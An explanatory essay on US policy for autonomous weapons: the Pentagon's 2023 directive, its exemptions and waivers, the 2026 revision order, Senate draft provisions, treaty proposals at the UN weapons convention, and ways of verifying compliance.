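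The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, leaving that to the under secretary for research. Human Rights Watch objected that the directive asks only for "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, whereas the 2012 version sought to "ensure" it. The new phrase is weaker but more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon is robust. Its main defect is that nobody outside the Pentagon knows how much confidence is sufficient. This matters because 30 trials without a failure support a much weaker claim about a drone's failure rate than 30,000 do.

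### Exemptions and exclusions

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior approval.

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as nobody intends them to work in an autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, which means equipment.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robot vessels, again only against equipment.
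- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables a radar.

The directive still requires exempt weapons to pass tests and a legal review, and their design must allow for human judgment, but it sets none of these requirements for excluded weapons. It excludes mines, the simplest autonomous weapons, although other rules cover them.

The table applies the text to six examples. The answers are interpretations, and the Pentagon has not published rulings on most of them.

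| Weapon | Does the directive apply? | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank mine | No | No | The directive excludes mines |
| Drone with terminal guidance, sent at a truck the pilot chose | Yes | No | It attacks only what an operator selected |
| Phalanx gun on a warship | Yes | No | It defends a crewed ship against missiles, and an operator can stop it |
| Automatic gun that guards a base against people | Yes | Yes | People are not equipment |
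| Drone that hunts any tank of one model | Yes | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably not | No | It is probably not a weapon system |

The exemption for equipment protects people less than it appears to, because equipment can have people inside. The second exemption covers weapons like Patriot, which targeted a Tornado aircraft in March 2003. Under the rule, the Tornado would have counted as equipment even though two men were inside it.

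The third exemption is wider than the second. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if it intercepts sudden or massed attacks, but the directive doesn't repeat this condition for weapons that defend robots. For example, an uncrewed boat on patrol far from any American ship might carry a gun that fires at craft that come too close. Its owners could call that defence, even if the approaching craft were a fishing boat. An operator would have to be able to stop the gun, but that helps only if the operator is watching and the link to the boat works.

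The directive also leaves a gap by relying on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of the policy under which the military fields them. Under the directive's flow chart, a weapon skips the senior review if the Pentagon intends to use it only semi-autonomously. Commanders must then keep to that use or go back for approval.

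### What the directive does not require

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and its senior review exists to approve or reject weapons that choose their own targets. Senator Peters told Selva in 2017 that the directive keeps a human in the loop, and in June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is also wrong as a description of practice, because a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless its operator stops it.

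The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them, "contrary to a number of news reports". It explains that human judgment over the use of force means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

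An officer could satisfy the rule without seeing a tank on a screen by sending the tank-hunting drone for half an hour into a valley that the officer knows and believes is free of civilians. Launching it over a town without checking the area would not satisfy the rule. The three senior officials decide which uses are acceptable, with little guidance from the text.

The Pentagon prefers the word "judgment" to "control", which many other governments use. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had dropped several references to control. A defence official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch says control covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. The choice of word matters because an officer may have excellent judgment about a drone but no way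 to call it back.

### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four officials who conduct them requests it. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The requirements for testing and legal review are in other parts of the directive, so on the plain wording they still apply. The directive does not set an expiry date for waivers or define urgent need.

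Some provision of this kind is reasonable. If an enemy suddenly fielded a drone that only an autonomous interceptor could catch, the delay from two rounds of review might get people killed. But weapons needed urgently are also the ones testers have had the least time to check, and an army at war can describe almost anything as urgent.

Congress has responded with laws, passed since 2023, that require the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, send them a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and notify Congress of any waiver. The Pentagon tells the public much less. In 2019, a little over six years after the senior review was created, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When asked about the review in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons,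 and DefenseScoop (2023) got the same answer that September.

For more than six years, no weapon had to undergo the review. The review might have deterred programme managers, leading them to design weapons that stayed within the exemptions, or the exemptions might have covered everything the military wanted at the time. Without the record of decisions, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or whether the officials have ever turned a weapon down.

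### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. It may have finished a revision without releasing it. By law it must report a change to the committees but need not publish it, and the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

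Under the memorandum, the new version must see to it that the military adopts AI deliberately and that its systems "respect the chain of command". It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention exemptions, waivers or human judgment. The drafters could comply by making the review faster or by making it much less thorough.

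The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. CSIS notes that this puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Until now the Pentagon could leave it unchanged for up to ten years, and in 2017 it reissued the 2012 version without substantive change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later, which is a good argument for annual reviews. However, a rule is less of a constraint on the Pentagon if the Pentagon can rewrite it each year.

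In a June letter, Gallego asked for answers by the 26th. He was worried mainly about American troops and the countries that host them. If a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians or allied soldiers, the host country might restrict American bases or overflights, which could give an adversary a motive to trick the weapon into an accident. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's drone warfare group had anyone assigned to reducing civilian harm. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

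Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-recognition study of automation bias, is less alarmed. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Their strong interest in weapons that work protects their own soldiers from friendly fire fairly well, but it protects civilians in another country less. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

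The timing matters because the Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The command would need authorisation from Congress and is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What Congress proposed

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence bill, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons. The framework came largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the framework stresses human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

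Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law. A secretary could then no longer abolish the reviews unilaterally. The table compares the committee's main additions with the directive.

| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | One permitted design among several | Human operators must be able to supervise |
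| Means to stop | Clear procedures for switching functions off | A way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Targeting records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Each service monitors its own weapons | One repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | No AI or autonomous system may decide to launch or detonate one |

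The supervision requirement could matter most. Read strictly, it would require human supervision of weapons that American policy now allows to operate without human approval or supervision. A radar-hunting drone that receives no messages after launch would not comply, and the tank-hunter might not either whenever the enemy jammed its link. The Pentagon would probably argue that a weapon designed to allow supervision complies even when jamming prevents it. Senators who wanted the weapons used as widely as possible may have intended that reading.

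A system that follows written rules can easily record its targeting logic, but a trained classifier has no readable rules to record. Its record could contain the picture, the software version, the label and the confidence score, which would be very useful to an investigator but would not explain why the classifier assigned that label. A drone that explodes also has to send its record before impact, when the link is most likely to be down.

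The repository, a shared record of near misses, may be the most useful item in the draft, although it limits neither autonomy nor intelligence. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the 2003 war, but nobody had told the crews. The repository would give commanders and testers a better chance of learning about such faults, provided that units report their own mistakes and somebody reads the reports. The Pentagon's operational test office would also have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

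The nuclear clause limits autonomy over a single decision. It still allows a language model to advise the person who makes that decision. It also does not cover AI that picks targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to ban in a separate bill. NOTUS reports that the committee's draft also forbade planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft did not explain in detail what that judgment would involve, so the least clear phrase in the directive would have become law largely unchanged.

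The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on. It is unconfirmed which of the Senate's provisions survived. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in those two titles refers to senior reviews, human judgment or targeting records.

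If a version of the Senate framework survived, it could be in a later title of the bill. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee had put an AI incident reporting programme and an update of the policy on autonomous systems under cyberspace matters in its draft. Both chambers had proposed some form of incident reporting, so that provision seems the most likely to last. As of 8 December, Congress had not yet passed the bill, so no version of the Senate framework was law.

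### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

American rules don't bind Russia or China, which is one reason many governments want a treaty. They have pursued one mainly through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

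Most proposals now would have governments ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and regulate the others. This avoids a total ban, which under a broad definition would outlaw the guns and missiles that defend ships, and shifts the debate to which weapons to ban.

The Red Cross, in the 2021 position paper that set out its definition, proposed two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. A drone that attacks a tank with a crew inside would escape the second ban, because it targets the tank. All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits:

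- They may attack only things that are military objectives by their nature, such as tanks. Bridges and ordinary lorries, which become lawful targets only through their location or use, would be off the list.
- The time, the area and the number of attacks must be small enough for a person to judge whether each attack is lawful.
- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
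- A person must be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off in time.

The tank-hunting drone does well on the first limit and could be made to meet the second. It fails the third if anyone lives in the valley, and the fourth when the enemy jams it. The CAPTOR mine, alone in deep water, would easily meet the third limit but not the fourth.

Only the ban on unpredictable weapons comes close to limiting how intelligent a weapon can be. A system that keeps learning after it has been tested would be hard to defend under the ban, and a large model might be too. But the ban is about a weapon's effects, so a simple weapon such as a landmine can also violate it.

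Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all other autonomous weapons. Some military powers would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, such as those whose effects users cannot control. That would add very little to existing law, though an agreed list might help a government lawyer stop a project early.

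The draft text that diplomats have been working on includes limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. These can do a lot without any improvement in the software. Suppose an area contains *d* civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the drones search *A* square kilometres, and their classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilian vehicles it sees. The expected number of civilian vehicles marked for attack is

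*E* = *fdA*.

Tanks could scatter over 314 square kilometres in 20 minutes. If a weapon searched that whole area, with two vehicles per square kilometre and a false alarm rate of 2%, it would wrongly mark about 13 vehicles as targets. If it searched only 20 square kilometres, it would wrongly mark fewer than one on average. Duration also matters because civilian vehicles that drive in during the search add to the total. A cap of three attacks would limit the damage even if the classifier were far less accurate than its makers believed.

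The draft lists these kinds of limit without giving figures. An older protocol of the same convention sets figures that engineers can design to, limiting how long a much simpler weapon can act on its own. Since 1996 it has required anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. No more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must disable the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of the mines laid still works after 120 days.

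The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions requires some weapons to have more autonomy. It bans bombs that scatter many small explosives, but exempts a weapon with fewer than ten of them if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and will destroy or disable itself if it finds none. The negotiators wanted to protect civilians from explosives that land anywhere and remain unexploded for years, and they decided that a few munitions that choose their own targets were better than hundreds that can't. Palmer Luckey makes a similar argument about mines that can't tell a school bus from a tank.

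### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference about every five years. At the one in November 2026, they gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be a legally binding protocol or a declaration that governments are free to ignore.

Governments probably had to leave that open to reach agreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and the governments that matter most to this decision want different things.

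The United States has opposed negotiating new international law on autonomous weapons and prefers voluntary commitments. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. Its 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI won more support, with 58 states endorsing it by November 2024. American officials have also argued that automated targeting can spare civilians by striking more accurately, so a broad ban might do harm. The evidence for this is mixed, but it is a serious argument against banning weapons merely for being autonomous.

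Russia says the existing law of war is enough and opposes a binding treaty. It was one of three states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, while 166 voted in favour. A year later, the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution, which more than 150 states supported.

Those votes give a rough idea of how isolated the two governments are, although voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than promising to give up a weapon. Human Rights Watch reported that by 2023 more than 70 countries regarded a treaty that both prohibits and restricts autonomous weapons as necessary and urgent. That year the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude one by 2026, but governments have only permission to write a draft.

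The states that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where a majority can go ahead without the objectors. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and again with cluster munitions. This produced strong rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Countries can also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, have left the mine treaty since 2025.

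A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three powers would leave out many of the states most likely to use such weapons. It might still change how those states' suppliers and allies behave, since an army that fights beside treaty members has to plan around what its partners are forbidden to do. Waiting for consensus is also risky, because drones that can choose targets are already at the front, and by late 2028 armies may depend on them too much to accept limits.

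### Whether anyone could check

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but counting drones would not show whether they are allowed to choose their own targets. Two identical drones can have different settings, and their owner can change the settings as soon as the inspector leaves. Russian inspectors would face this problem with the American weapons that are semi-autonomous by policy alone, as would American inspectors with similar Russian weapons.

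The table sorts the main rules by what they limit and by how far an outsider could check them.

| Rule | What it limits | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's senior reviews | Autonomy, through procedure | Congress can, from the reports it receives |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomy, loosely | Hardly, without a definition |
| Senate draft's supervision and stop functions | Autonomy | Partly, by examining the weapon |
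| Senate draft's records and incident repository | Neither | The owner's own officials could |
| Nuclear-launch prohibition | Autonomy over one decision | A rival could not |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Autonomy | Partly, from records or a captured weapon |
| Red Cross ban on unpredictable weapons | Autonomy, and in effect some intelligence | Only with the owner's test results |
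| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Autonomy | Partly, from the software's target library |
| Self-destruction of scattered mines | Autonomy in time | Yes, by testing a sample |

None of the rules in the table requires a weapon to be simple. Lawmakers and diplomats have restricted weapons' autonomy but put almost no limits on their intelligence, probably because simplicity by itself protects nobody. The rule on mines is the easiest to verify because mines are so simple that a tester can lay a thousand and count how many are still live after 120 days.

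For weapons that run on software, records are the more promising way to verify compliance. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep sealed records of each attack by a remotely operated weapon, including the operator's decision. To make later edits detectable, the armed force would compute each record's hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if any entry changes. It would hand over the hash at the time and keep the record secret. In a dispute, inspectors could request the record and check it against the hash.

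They would not need to see every attack. If a share *p* of the attacks broke the rules and inspectors opened *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one attack in 20 lacked a human decision, opening 60 records would have about a 95% chance of exposing the practice. Most of the military secrets in the unopened records would stay hidden.

The scheme works only if the owner logs every attack, and a government could cheat by leaving out the forbidden ones. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with wreckage or satellite pictures to notice a gap. A log can also show that an officer pressed a button without showing that the officer thought about it, so approvals that take a few seconds would pass. No large military has agreed to let a rival inspect its combat records.

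Enemies in a war do a cruder version of the inspectors' work by examining captured weapons. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Russian drones, including the V2U. A captured drone's software can show which kinds of target it will attack, whether it has a time limit and whether it waits for an operator. These inspections need no treaty or consent, but they happen only after the weapon is in use, and they reveal little about the orders a particular crew gave.
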